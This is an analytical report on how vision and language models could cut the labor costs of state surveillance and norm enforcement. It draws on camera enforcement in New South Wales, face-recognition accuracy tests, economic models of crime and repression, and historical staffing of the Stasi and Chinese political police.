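# How Better Vision and Language Models Lower the Cost of Norm Enforcement by States

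## What enforcing a norm costs a state and which steps models can do

Norm enforcement is what a state does to make people follow a rule, written or unwritten, from noticing a violation to punishing it. Such rules include speed limits, dress codes and bans on insulting the president. People have done most of the work. Officers watch junctions, clerks read files, and censors read letters. Their time is expensive, so states enforce most rules only in part. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), a paper on AI and legal institutions, attributes this partial enforcement to the limited capacity of human organizations and warns that AI agents could make it possible to detect and penalize even the most minor infractions.

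Three kinds of trained program can take over some of that labor. Vision models recognize faces, objects, license plates or actions in images and video. Language models read and write text, and can classify, summarize and translate it. Vision-language models handle images and text together, so an official can search footage using a written description. How much each saves depends on which part of the work it takes over.

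### The enforcement chain

Enforcement has five steps: observe, identify, interpret, decide and sanction. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) groups these into surveillance, analysis and action, and uses red-light cameras to show that a machine can do all three. A sensor detects the car, software looks up the plate to find the owner's address, and a printer produces the ticket. The paper's "analysis" stage covers everything from identifying a suspect to reaching a verdict. The five-step division separates these tasks because a program that reads plates almost perfectly may still be unreliable at deciding guilt.

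Take the rule against holding a phone while driving. In the Australian state of New South Wales the police used to enforce it alone. An officer saw the driver, pulled the car over, inspected the object and wrote the notice, which put the whole chain in one pair of hands. The police issued about 37,500 such notices in 2018. The state's transport department, Transport for NSW (2019), described to a parliamentary inquiry how cameras would split up the job:

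- **Observe.** Cameras with an infrared flash photograph each passing vehicle, at a shallow angle to catch a phone at the ear and at a steep angle to catch one in the lap.
- **Interpret.** Software picks out the images that probably show an offense and deletes the rest, usually within an hour, before any person sees them. The camera contractor's staff then look at a cropped picture without plate, time or place, and drop the unclear cases.
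- **Identify.** The license plate leads to the vehicle's registered operator. Nobody has to recognize the driver, because the law holds the operator responsible unless he or she names someone else.
- **Decide.** An officer of Revenue NSW, the state's revenue agency, checks the image independently.
- **Sanction.** The agency sends a penalty notice, for $344 in 2019. The recipient can ask for a free review or go to court.

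Neighboring Queensland also leaves the decision to a person. According to the Queensland Government's *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras*, software discards images with no suspected offense and an authorized officer reviews the rest.

Some of the saving in New South Wales came from law. A photograph can show a dark rectangle in a driver's hand but cannot prove that it is a phone. Transport for NSW feared that drivers would contest their notices on that ground, so the government's bill had courts presume the object was a phone unless the driver showed otherwise on the balance of probabilities. Moving the burden of proof would remove this difficulty, which a better model would not have done, and make cases cheaper to decide, but it would disadvantage drivers.

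To enforce a ban on criticizing officials, a state first has to observe what people say by obtaining posts, messages or broadcasts. It then has to identify the speaker by tying an account to a person, which is slow unless users must register under their real names. Interpretation used to be the expensive step. "The minister has outdone himself again" may be praise or mockery, and until recently someone had to read it, along with thousands of harmless sentences, to judge which. Deciding and sanctioning may require a trial, or only a police visit and a deleted account.

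### A cost formula

The state's bill has three terms:

total cost = (hours observed × cost per hour) + (alerts × cost of checking one) + (cases × cost of deciding and sanctioning)

An alert is a system's report of a match or violation, which a person may then check. The cost per hour covers the camera, storage, computing and review labor, meaning the human work of watching or reading what the equipment collects. For speech, hours are the time it would take to read the material. The cost per hour excludes one-off costs, such as building a camera network or training a model.

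In the first half of 2019, the New South Wales pilot checked over 8.5 million vehicles and found over 100,000 drivers using phones illegally, about 1.2%. Suppose that a person needs five seconds to look at one vehicle's pictures, thirty seconds to check an alert and ten minutes to handle a case, and that the software raises two alerts for every real offender. (These four figures are invented.) Looking at every vehicle's pictures would take about 11,800 hours. Checking only the software's alerts would take about 1,700 hours, 86% less. Handling the 100,000 cases would take another 16,700 hours either way, so total staff time would fall by only 36%.

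Even that overstates the software's benefit, since no state would have hired people to watch 8.5 million cars. The paperwork for the police's 37,500 notices in 2018 would have taken about 6,250 hours, at ten minutes each. Fining everyone the cameras caught in half a year would take more than two and a half times as long.

### What each kind of model does

A developer trains a vision model to detect drivers holding phones by showing it many labeled photographs of drivers with and without phones in their hands, and adjusting the model until its output separates the two groups. The trained model then gives each new photograph a score. Face recognition turns each face into a list of numbers, with similar lists for two pictures of the same person. The system compares a passer-by's list with those of the people on a watchlist and scores the similarity. Plate readers only transcribe characters,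 and an ordinary database search supplies the name.

Vision models therefore reduce the labor in the first term and much of the work of identification. They also introduce the second term, because a camera system that sorts millions of pictures produces many alerts to check, while an officer who sees a phone through a windshield has none. They do not change the third term.

A language model can apply an instruction, such as "say whether this post criticizes a public official, and which one", to one post after another. Older filters matched keywords, so they missed nicknames and flagged innocent uses of a listed word. A language model can use the surrounding sentences and work across languages. It reduces the reading in the first term and some of the second, because it can summarize an account's history for the person checking an alert. It can also slightly reduce the third by drafting notices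 and case files. It cannot find out who owns an anonymous account unless the text identifies the owner, and it cannot make an arrest. States could already save the cost of hearings by not holding them, without a language model.

Vision-language models reduce one-off costs in particular. A developer who has built a phone detector must collect new labeled pictures to catch unbelted passengers. With a vision-language model, an official types a sentence describing the new offense and the system returns the frames that match. The official can switch from searching for a kind of conduct to searching for a kind of banner in the same way. Experiments are needed to establish how accurate these searches are compared with a purpose-built detector or a person.

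### Match thresholds and false alerts

The system issues an alert only when a score passes a cutoff called the match threshold, which the operator can set. A lower threshold catches more violators but also produces more false alerts, which flag people who are not on the watchlist or have broken no rule.

Live face recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested one such product. The British laboratory used video from 2022 police deployments in London and Cardiff, in which 401 volunteers walked past the cameras about 4,000 times in all, and ran it against roughly 180,000 faces.

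| Match threshold | Listed people recognized | False alert rate | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 48 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 21 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 7 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 2 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0.00% | 0 |

The zero in the last row comes from about 4,000 passes, far fewer than a busy street would have. As long as the false alert rate is small, it grows in proportion to the size of the watchlist, because each added face could happen to resemble a passer-by. For a list of 18,000, the laboratory expects one false alert in 5,700 passes at threshold 55 and one in 830 at threshold 45. In a crowd of 100,000 that included 50 people on that list, lowering the threshold from 55 to 45 would find about two more of the 50 and raise the number of false alerts from about 18 to about 120.

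Thresholds do not carry over from one product to another. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software behind Britain's national police database, which searches still photographs and scores them on a different scale. Lowering that threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 raised correct matches from 91.9% to 99.8% and the share of searches that returned a wrong person from 0% to 32.6%.

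Lowering the threshold in the formula adds a few cases and many alerts. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics*, guidance for British police forces, warns against chasing the highest recognition rate because staff may be unable to manage the false alerts that come with it. The College's *Terminology* counts the human decision as part of a system's accuracy, which makes sense only if the human really decides. A state can always save staff time by barely checking. In an extreme example from war, *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) cites investigative reports that Israeli analysts using Lavender, a system that recommends military targets, spent 20 seconds on each one, confirming only that the target was male. The Israeli military says that its analysts verify targets against international law.

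Mistaken police stops also harm the people stopped, and the state's spending does not reflect that harm. It also falls unevenly across groups. In the Corsight test, the false alert rate at threshold 45 was 5.02% for Black women and 0.12% for white people. At thresholds of 55 and above, there were too few false alerts to show a statistically significant difference.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

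People who say AI makes enforcement cheaper may mean that each observation costs less, that the state spends less in total, or that the state punishes more people. Any of these can be true without the others.

Showing that the cost per observation has fallen requires comparing the price or staff hours for the same material, such as a thousand hours of footage or a thousand posts, reviewed by people and then with a model. Both methods must find about as many violations, and the model's figure must include the work of checking its alerts. A vendor's figure for processing speed doesn't include the number of violations found or the work of checking alerts.

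Total spending on enforcement has to be measured from budgets and payrolls, including contractors and equipment. If an hour of observation becomes 90% cheaper and the state watches twenty times as many hours, it spends twice as much on observation as before. Economists call this a rebound, in which a lower cost per unit leads to more surveillance and sometimes to higher total spending. Saving staff hours on watching does not necessarily lower spending either, because the watchers may move to other duties.

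Measuring how many more people a system gets punished requires records of fines, arrests, detentions and court cases, compared with a similar place or period without the system. Counts of detections are far easier to find. An October 2026 press release, the West Midlands Combined Authority's *“Belt up and switch off” Mayor issues urgent warning*, reported that an English road trial had captured almost 19,000 images of seatbelt and phone offenses in two weeks, but that is not a count of fines. The New South Wales pilot detected over 100,000 drivers and penalized none of them, because it was only a trial. Revenue is also a misleading measure. The Australian motoring organization NRMA attributes a spike in income from fines to companies that failed to name the driver and so paid more than $2,100 an offense, compared with $434 for an individual. And if drivers know about the cameras and put their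 phones away, as deterrence theory predicts, punishments may fall while enforcement gets stronger.

Lower enforcement costs do not by themselves mean that states will enforce more. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, a July 2026 essay on the site Schneier on Security, observes that work that used to need human analysts is now automated, and forecasts systems that will notice littering or jaywalking and fine the offender at once. Automation lowers the cost, but the forecast also requires a government that wants to fine every litterer and a public that lets it.

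### Accepted rules and repressive use

Nearly everyone accepts the ban on using a hand-held phone while driving. Transport for NSW counted 12 deaths and 212 injuries between 2012 and 2018 in crashes involving a hand-held phone, and expected the cameras to prevent over 100 fatal and serious-injury crashes in five years. Enforcing a ban on criticizing officials takes the same five steps, so one cannot tell from the steps alone which kind of norm a state is enforcing.

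Repressive use means enforcement that punishes conduct protected by international human rights law, or that punishes by means this law forbids. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) interprets the treaty right to free expression. A restriction must rest on a published and precise law, serve one of a few listed aims, such as public order or the rights of others, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. The state must demonstrate the threat it invokes. The ban on criticism fails this test because the committee holds that even heads of state are legitimately open to criticism and that states should not prohibit criticism of institutions such as the army. A state may still police speech to protect voters from intimidation. The committee also counts dress as a form of expression, so dress codes must meet the same test. As for the means of punishment, the EU's common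 position on arms exports classes torture, arbitrary detention and other major violations of human rights as internal repression.

The test applies to each use of a system, regardless of the country or product. Sania and colleagues, who compared six systems from the United States to China, likewise treat authoritarianism as a set of practices that can occur under any type of government. One of their cases is Sfera, which Moscow introduced to let metro riders pay with their faces. By 2022, according to reports they cite, the authorities had used it to identify and detain 141 residents over protests. Those detentions were repressive, although collecting fares with the same system was not.

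The labor that models save also used to restrain states. Hartzog and colleagues argue that legislators wrote many laws on the assumption that officers would be lenient and could not be everywhere, and they propose that a state that automates one stage of enforcement should deliberately keep human judgment in another. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, adds that a commander with a largely automated force has fewer officers to win over. But officers can also use their discretion to spare a friend or single out a stranger, and nobody would keep phone enforcement slow for its own sake. The argument is strongest for rules like the ban on criticism, where a reader who quietly lets a post go spares someone a punishment that should not exist.

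## What economic theory predicts when watching becomes cheap

When watching people becomes cheaper, a state can afford to do more of it. How much more it watches, and whom it punishes, depends on choices made by officials and by the people they watch. Economists and political scientists have modeled those choices, first for ordinary crime and later for political control.

### Becker's model of crime

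The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), treated breaking a rule as a choice like any other. In its simplest form, for a person who neither likes nor dislikes risk, the model has a person break a rule if

gain > probability of detection × penalty

Suppose using a phone at the wheel is worth $10 to a driver and the fine is $100. If the police catch 5% of offenders, the expected fine is $5 and the driver uses the phone. If they catch 20%, the expected fine is $20 and the driver doesn't. The driver's choice changes at 10%. The probability in Becker's model covers conviction as well as detection, so a camera raises it only if the later steps of enforcement can handle the extra cases.

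The state could also have deterred this driver at 5% detection by raising the fine above $200. Raising a fine costs little, while catching more offenders used to require more officers. Becker notes that wages and salaries made up 85–90% of police costs in the United States of the 1960s. He suggests that the high cost of detection is why many states in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few offenders and punished them harshly. By this reasoning, a state would save the most money with almost no policing and ruinous fines. States stop short of this partly because judges and juries may refuse to convict when the penalty is very high.

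Suppose, with invented numbers, that each percentage point of detection probability costs the state $1,000 and each dollar of the fine costs it $100 in legal challenges and political trouble. Every row below gives an expected fine of $10, just enough to deter the driver.

| Detection rate | Fine | State's cost at $1,000 a point | State's cost at $250 a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200 | $25,000 | $21,250 |
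| 10% | $100 | **$20,000** | $12,500 |
| 20% | $50 | $25,000 | **$10,000** |
| 40% | $25 | $42,500 | $12,500 |

When cameras cut the cost of detection by three quarters, the cheapest policy moves from catching 10% of offenders and fining them $100 to catching 20% and fining them $50. The state's total spending falls by half.

Becker's general model gives a less definite prediction. It assumes that the state minimizes the sum of the damage from offenses, the cost of catching and convicting people, and the social cost of punishing them. Better police technology makes it cheaper to raise the detection rate, which favors more detection, but it also makes each offense cheaper to process, which weakens the reason for deterring it. The best penalty therefore falls, while the best detection rate can rise or fall. Becker thought this might explain why punishments had grown milder as police technology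 improved. But his sum includes the suffering of the people punished. A ruler who ignores that suffering has less reason to reduce penalties, and might keep long prison terms for critics while catching more of them.

Drivers also differ in how much they want to use the phone. Suppose the fine is $100 and 10,000 drivers have gains from using the phone that are spread evenly between $0 and $20. At 5% detection, 7,500 of them offend and the state catches 375. At 10%, 5,000 offend and it catches 500. At 15%, 2,500 offend and it catches 375, and at 20% nobody offends. The number of cases rises and then falls as detection improves.

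This analysis assumes that innocent people are never punished. Becker mentions arrests and trials without conviction only as a possible extension, but they matter for systems that produce false alerts. If careful drivers face a 12% chance of a wrongful $100 fine, obeying the rule costs them $12 on average. With a 20% chance of being caught, breaking it costs only $8 more than obeying, so the driver who gains $10 from using a phone will do so again. A state that lowers its match threshold and doesn't check the alerts can therefore deter less.

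### The rebound

Paying people $50 an hour to watch 1,000 hours of footage costs $50,000. If software does it for $1 an hour, the same footage costs $1,000. If the state then watches 100,000 hours, it pays $100,000, twice the original cost. Spending rises if the state watches more than 50 times as much footage as before, and falls if it watches less than that.

In the extreme case, known as the Jevons paradox, greater efficiency increases total use. According to Wikipedia's *Jevons paradox*, the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that coal consumption had soared after James Watt's steam engine used coal more efficiently. An article from The Economist, excerpted in The Living Library's *Tech tycoons have got the economics of AI wrong*, says that rebounds are typically too small to cancel the savings and that the outcome depends on demand. A police force that records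 footage from thousands of cameras but looks at almost none of it has far more unmet demand than a road agency with forty dangerous junctions.

The rebound also raises the other costs in the formula. Suppose that people watching 1,000 hours find ten violations, and that each costs $200 to decide and punish. With $50,000 for watching, the total is $52,000. Software watching 100,000 hours at the same rate of violations finds 1,000, which cost $200,000 to handle. If the watching costs $100,000 and the software also raises 10,000 alerts that cost $5 each to check, the total is $350,000, more than half of it for handling violations.

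Few states would pay to punish every violation they detected. They could watch less, wait for deterrence to reduce the number of cases, or record all the violations and pursue only some. In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2025) warns about the last option. Pervasive surveillance could give American police grounds to arrest almost anyone for something minor, such as jaywalking, and officials could then choose their targets for political reasons. The temptation is stronger when watching is cheap and punishment is expensive, because the state has a long list of offenders and money to prosecute only a few.

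### Control through reputation

Becker's state does its own punishing. In *Digital dystopia* (2021), the economist Jean Tirole modeled a state that gets strangers to do it.

Each person in the model chooses whether to treat other people decently and whether to conform politically. Both can be burdensome, and people differ in how much they dislike conforming. Everyone wants a reputation for decency, but only the government cares about other people's politics. It observes both choices and publishes a score based on a rule it has announced in advance.

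If the government publishes separate scores for decency and obedience, strangers look only at the decency score. If it publishes a single score, and gives a good one only to people who are both decent and obedient, a dissenter looks to strangers like someone who might cheat them. Suppose a good score is worth 8 to a woman, and she gives up 3 by being decent and 4 by obeying. With separate scores, she is decent but dissents. With a single score, she is decent and obeys, since 8 exceeds 7. Her cousin also gives up 3 by being decent but gives up 6 by obeying, so he would have to give up 9 for something worth 8. He dissents, and since decency alone won't earn him a good score, he stops being decent too.

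So the combined score produces more obedience and less decency, and in Tirole's model a government chooses it only if it cares enough about obedience to accept the damage. (He derives the value of a good score instead of fixing it at a number like 8. It shrinks under bundling, because a bad score may now mean only that someone is a dissident.)

The scheme works only if private firms cannot sell a score for decency alone. People must also know that obedience counts, or the score cannot influence them, and they must deal mostly with strangers. Relatives and old neighbors already know whether someone is decent, so the combined score changes nothing in a society where most dealings are among such people.

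In an extension of Tirole's model, the government also lowers the scores of people who associate with dissenters. This requires mapping who knows whom, and Tirole points out that face recognition and AI have substantially cut the cost of doing so. Friends drop the dissenter to protect their own scores, so the public takes over part of the sanctioning work counted in the cost formula. Tirole argues that this is attractive even to a government with prisons, since repression brings condemnation from abroad and becomes expensive once it extends beyond a small minority.

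He calls the paper an exercise in "(social) science fiction" and does not claim that governments have already created such a society on a large scale. Chinese experiments with social credit prompted the model, but he warns that their terms were still changing. For this report, the model's weakest assumption is that strangers consult the score and trust it.

### Preventing opposition before it forms

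Technology also helps people organize. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021), by the political scientists Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu, models both effects in one game.

A government chooses how much effort, *r*, to put into preventive repression, which means monitoring and disrupting opponents before they can mobilize. At the same time, an opposition group chooses how much effort, *p*, to put into organizing. The government falls only if prevention fails and the mobilization then succeeds. Effort is a burden for both sides, and better technology, *t*, reduces that burden for both.

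In the worked example, *r* is also the probability that prevention succeeds and *p* the probability that a mobilized opposition wins, so the government falls with probability (1 − *r*) × *p*. Effort costs the government *r*²/(2*t*) and the opposition *p*²/(2*t*). Each side raises its effort until a little more would cost as much as it gained, which gives *r* = *tp* for the government and *p* = *t*(1 − *r*) for the opposition. Together these give *r* = *t*²/(1 + *t*²) and *p* = *t*/(1 + *t*²).

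| Technology *t* | Prevention succeeds | Opposition wins if it mobilizes | Government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 3 | 90% | 30% | 3% |

Better technology endangers the government until *t* reaches about 0.58, then protects it. Between 0.58 and 1, the opposition still tries harder as *t* rises, but prevention improves fast enough to outweigh the extra effort. Beyond 1, the opposition also tries less hard because it expects so much repression. Repression rises with *t* throughout the table. Dragu and Lupu prove that this rise in repression holds well beyond the example, even when technology only makes organizing easier, since the government responds to the stronger threat.

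If only the government's costs fall, it always becomes less likely to lose power. Dragu and Lupu cite face recognition as a tool of little use to protesters. Language models better fit the case where costs fall for both sides, because organizers can also use them to write and translate. Which case applies depends partly on whether the government can allow tools of control while blocking tools of organizing. A government that can do this is safer than one that has to accept both.

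The theory also changes how to read human rights records. Police can shoot or arrest protesters only when people protest, so a government that prevents protests will commit fewer of these abuses. An observer who counts only violence will see an improvement.

### The ruler's dependence on enforcers

In Dragu and Lupu's game the government is a single player, and its trouble with its own agents appears only as part of the cost of repression. Informants invent reports to please their handlers. Officers take bribes, work slowly, warn friends or refuse orders. *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships* (Svolik 2012) opens with David Hume's remark that an emperor could drive his subjects like beasts but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". The political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes a model in which the agent himself threatens the regime,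 so a ruler has to decide whether to recruit one at all.

Software that watches and reads would let the ruler rely on fewer of these people. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), this would weaken two checks on the ruler. A security force can overthrow the government or stand aside while others do, and its members can refuse particular orders. Tokson adds that employees can become whistleblowers. His example is South Korea in 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. Staff and legislators barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back, and the soldiers did not fire.

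Those soldiers, though, were at the last step of enforcement, and vision and language models don't do that job. Tokson describes Chinese patrol robots that recognize a wanted person and follow him until the police arrive, so someone still has to make the arrest. The argument applies fully only to machines that use force themselves. Recognition and reading software instead replaces the clerk who might have pretended not to notice a post or a face.

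Automated enforcement still needs engineers and operators, who are fewer and more powerful than the clerks they replace. Suppose that 5% of any group would secretly help the opposition. Among 1,000 clerks there would be about 50, each able to save some of the posts he reviewed. Among ten engineers there is a 40% chance of at least one, who might be able to disable the system for a whole city. But a ruler can vet ten people more closely than a thousand, so it is unclear whether a smaller staff helps the ruler or the opposition. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and forecasts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because they will be unable to control autonomous systems and will face growing numbers of redundant, disaffected citizens.

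People under surveillance can also hide what they think. Dragu and Lupu recall Augusto Pinochet, who called a referendum on his rule in Chile in 1988, confident of winning, and lost. After 15 years of repression, he had little way of telling support from fear. A state using a language model to read flattering posts would have the same difficulty. In a similar commercial case, *Digital Hermits*, by Miklós-Thal, Goldfarb and colleagues, models a firm that learns to infer private facts from harmless data, and finds that the share of new users who share no data with it grows. Customers can withhold data from a firm more easily than pedestrians can avoid a street camera, so hiding should work better against systems that read opinions than against systems that recognize faces.

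A ruler is not necessarily hurt when people hide their views. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* that under heavy repression the opposition is also unsure how popular the ruler is, because people who hide their views from the police also hide them from one another.

### Predictions that data can test

The models agree on some outcomes and leave others open. Four can be checked against records.

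1. **Police staffing.** If a state watches no more than before, software should reduce the number of police. If it watches much more, it should need fewer people at screens and more to check alerts, make arrests and handle cases, and total numbers could stay flat. A test therefore needs staffing by type of job, which economists have examined in China. The loyalty argument adds that rulers who fear their own police should cut more posts than the budget requires.

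2. **Cases.** Fines and arrests should rise when detection improves, then fall if people start to comply. A count that stays high suggests that people cannot avoid the offense, that the penalty is too small, or that many alerts are false. On Becker's account penalties should also become lighter, and if they do not, the state is probably minimizing something other than social harm.

3. **Unrest.** Past Dragu and Lupu's turning point, protests should become rarer, along with the violence police use against them. A plain comparison of places with and without cameras could show the reverse, because governments buy the equipment where they expect trouble. In China, purchases of AI and cameras follow unrest, according to Beraja, in *Artificial Intelligence and Governments*. A fair test has to compare places with similar histories of protest.

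4. **Spending.** It should fall where demand for watching is limited and rise where a large stock of unwatched footage or unread text lets the state expand. Neither result would show how well the state represses. Dragu and Gieczewski (2024), in *Strength in Numbers?*, show with a formal model that as corruption and similar problems worsen inside the security services, spending can go up while repressive capacity goes down. If software removes some of the corrupt officers, the reverse could happen, and a shrinking police budget could buy more control.

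## Records of surveillance labor before automated recognition

Testing predictions about police staffing and spending requires a baseline of how many people states used when they watched and read by hand, and how those people spent their time. East Germany left the fullest record, because its secret police kept statistics on its own staff and a public archive now holds its files. For the United States, two researchers calculated the cost of following one suspect by several methods. The numbers for China are rougher, and researchers inferred most of them from local yearbooks or from what people in the surveillance business told them.

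### The Stasi

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, was East Germany's secret police and foreign intelligence service. On October 31, 1989, days before the Berlin Wall opened, it had 91,015 full-time staff. Gieseke, in *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, a handbook on the ministry, takes this number from the ministry's own personnel records. The number includes guards, typists and informants on full-time pay, but not the employees of firms the ministry controlled, such as a construction company. According to the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive, the Stasi had one staff member for about every 180 inhabitants. The Soviet KGB had one for almost 600.

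Most of these people had jobs other than spying. In 1985 the ministry's personnel department worked out what share of the ministry's staff did each task, and the last column below applies those shares to the 1989 total.

| Task | Share of staff | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and security | 22.0% | 20,000 |
| Case officers ("political-operative" staff) | 15.0% | 13,700 |
| Logistics and other support | 13.6% | 12,400 |
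| Radio and other technical operations | 11.0% | 10,000 |
| Management | 8.9% | 8,100 |
| Typing | 6.7% | 6,100 |
| Passport control and searches for wanted people | 5.6% | 5,100 |
| Everything else | 17.2% | 15,700 |

The table has no separate row for reading and filing. The number of typists is a minimum for this work, since case officers also wrote and read reports, and the staff who checked mail were in other categories. According to the Bundesarchiv, only a fairly small part of the staff dealt with dissidents, critical writers and churches from the 1960s on, while mass surveillance and its supporting bureaucracy took up more and more people. The Stasi Records Archive holds 111 kilometers of documents, including about 12 kilometers of file cards from some 5,700 separate indexes.

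The Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi documents, describes the manual work of Department M, which checked the mail. Its staff compared passing letters with large boards that listed wanted names and addresses. They kept an alphabetical card index of who was writing to whom and added details from the police register of residents. Couriers took letters to Stasi buildings, where staff steamed them open, copied them, and resealed or kept them.

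People checked envelopes against a watchlist on the boards. The card index then let officers look up a name quickly, but an officer who wanted to know which letter writers were complaining about food shortages would have had to go back and read the copies of the letters.

The Stasi also had about 189,000 informants. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) attributes this figure to the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, whose study raised an earlier estimate of 174,000. Informants and full-time staff together made up roughly one in 60 inhabitants.

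The informants' work varied so much that the Bundesarchiv warns against using their number to judge how deeply the Stasi penetrated society. Some 30,000 served mainly to keep the network secret, for instance by lending a mailbox or an apartment for meetings. Another 33,000 were open supporters of the regime, so people were less likely to confide in them. Just under 4,000 were assigned to infiltrate groups the Stasi considered hostile. Informants were a cheap way to observe, but somebody had to meet them, write down what they said and file it. The Stasi delegated part of that work to about 4,500 informants who supervised others.

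The Stasi's full-time staff more than doubled between 1968 and 1982. During these years of détente, West German relatives and journalists could enter East Germany more easily, so there were more contacts to watch. The department that tapped telephones nearly quadrupled in size. Gieseke does not think historians can yet explain the growth conclusively, but he points to the new visitors and diplomats and to a leadership that distrusted its own population.

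The ministry faced few financial limits for most of this time because it stood outside East Germany's normal planning system. In January 1983, as the economy struggled, the minister, Erich Mielke, ordered a halt to staff growth. He cited the shortage of funds and the security risk of such a large staff. Theories of a ruler's dependence on his enforcers would predict his worry about the security risk. Growth slowed from about 4% a year to under 2%, but did not stop until 1987. Two years later, the ministry's heavily armed staff did not resist when demonstrators occupied their offices.

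### The price of following a suspect

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the US Supreme Court held that police had conducted a search under the Constitution when they attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito joked that doing the same in the eighteenth century would have required a very tiny constable hiding in a coach. He also argued that such tracking used to be so expensive that people could count on the police not doing it. He gave no prices, but *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) later provided them.

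The cost estimate is for a hypothetical case in which FBI agents secretly follow one vehicle around the clock through a city and its suburbs. It includes only the costs that each new case adds, not the purchase of cars and devices.

The calculation starts with an agent's pay. Average base pay was $65,552. Adding about 20% for location, then 25% for long hours, then 33% for benefits gives $130,962 a year. Agents work about 2,600 hours a year, so an hour costs about $50. (At that rate, the Stasi's 13,700 case officers would have cost about $1.8 billion a year.)

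A target can easily notice or lose a single agent on foot. Five agents, who together cost $250 an hour, can surround the target so that one always has a clear path to follow. If the target drives, the team also needs five cars. Bankston and Soltani assumed that the target drives a quarter of the time at 35 miles an hour. At the tax authority's rate of 55.5 cents a mile, each car costs about $5 an hour to run, so five agents and five cars cost $275 an hour.

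The other methods replace agents with equipment. A beeper is a radio transmitter hidden on the suspect's car, which two agents follow from a distance. A GPS device reports its position over a network, so nobody has to follow it. Fitting the device takes an hour, as does removing it, and each job needs one agent to work and another to keep lookout. The labor costs $200 in total, and the network subscription adds $40 a month. A phone company can locate a customer's phone without anyone visiting the car.

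| Method | Cost per hour, one day | Cost per hour, 28 days | Total, 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars, one agent in each | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a beeper | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

The last row shows the lowest hourly cost in the study. Sprint charged the police a flat $30 a month per target, which comes to about 4.5 cents an hour over 28 days (672 hours). The phone companies' prices date from 2009.

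Tracking a person with five cars for 28 days cost 770 times as much as using a GPS device. Soltani, in *The Cost of Surveillance*, says that GPS is 28 times cheaper, which is the ratio for a single day. The ratio grows with time because nearly all the cost of GPS tracking comes from fitting and removing the device.

After the *Jones* ruling, the FBI said that it had 3,000 GPS trackers in use. Bankston and Soltani calculate that secretly tailing that many people would take 15,000 agents working around the clock, more than the 13,785 the Bureau had. Since a week has 168 hours and an agent works about 50, continuous coverage would take around 50,000 agents.

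These figures cover the cost of obtaining the location data, but the paper explicitly excludes the cost of reviewing it or using it in an investigation. This favors the newer methods, because an agent in a car does much of the reviewing while following the suspect. The agent sees whom the suspect meets and how long a visit to a warehouse lasts. A GPS device produces a month of coordinates that someone must then interpret.

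Suppose an agent spends an hour a day reviewing the coordinates, an invented but modest amount. Review then adds $1,400 to the $240 for collection. The five cars still cost 113 times as much as GPS, but review makes up 85% of the GPS bill. Switching from the GPS device to Sprint's $30 service would save only 13% of the total. Software that cut the daily review to five minutes would save 78%. Reviewing coordinates for all 3,000 of the FBI's targets, at an hour a day each, would occupy 420 agents full time.

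GPS and phone tracking had already made it cheaper to collect information. Ordinary software could help analyze location data, for example by flagging every visit to a certain address. But until recently, a person had to look at footage or listen to conversations to find out what was in them. Vision and language models therefore reduce a different cost, that of reviewing what has been collected.

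Bankston and Soltani propose that courts treat a tenfold fall in cost as a sign that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy. If courts counted only collection costs, as Bankston and Soltani do in their table, the rule would not cover a program that made reviewing existing footage a hundred times cheaper. Their essay covers only location tracking and leaves data mining to later work.

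### Informants and political police in China

The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in his book *The Sentinel State* (2024) that surveillance in China depends more on labor and organization than on cameras. He describes his method in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024). China has nearly 3,000 county-level jurisdictions, and most publish yearbooks that report local achievements, including police work. Pei collected the numbers that slipped into these yearbooks and used them to make national estimates.

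A separate branch of China's police handles political threats, and its officers are the closest equivalent to the Stasi's. Pei (2024), in *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy*, estimates that they make up 3–5% of the country's roughly 2 million uniformed police, or 60,000 to 100,000 people. The estimate is based on figures from a handful of places. In Puyang, a mid-sized city, the branch had 40 officers in 1993, or 2.4% of the local force. In one district of Urumqi, it had 24 in 2012, or 5.7%. Urumqi is the capital of Xinjiang, where police recruitment later surged, so a national average hides large differences between places.

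By this estimate, China has one political police officer for every 14,000 to 23,000 people. Pei compares this with the Stasi's ratio and concludes that China's secret police is unusually small. But the Stasi's total includes its guards, typists and foreign spies. Its 13,700 case officers alone amounted to one for about every 1,200 East Germans, still 12 to 19 times as many per head as in China.

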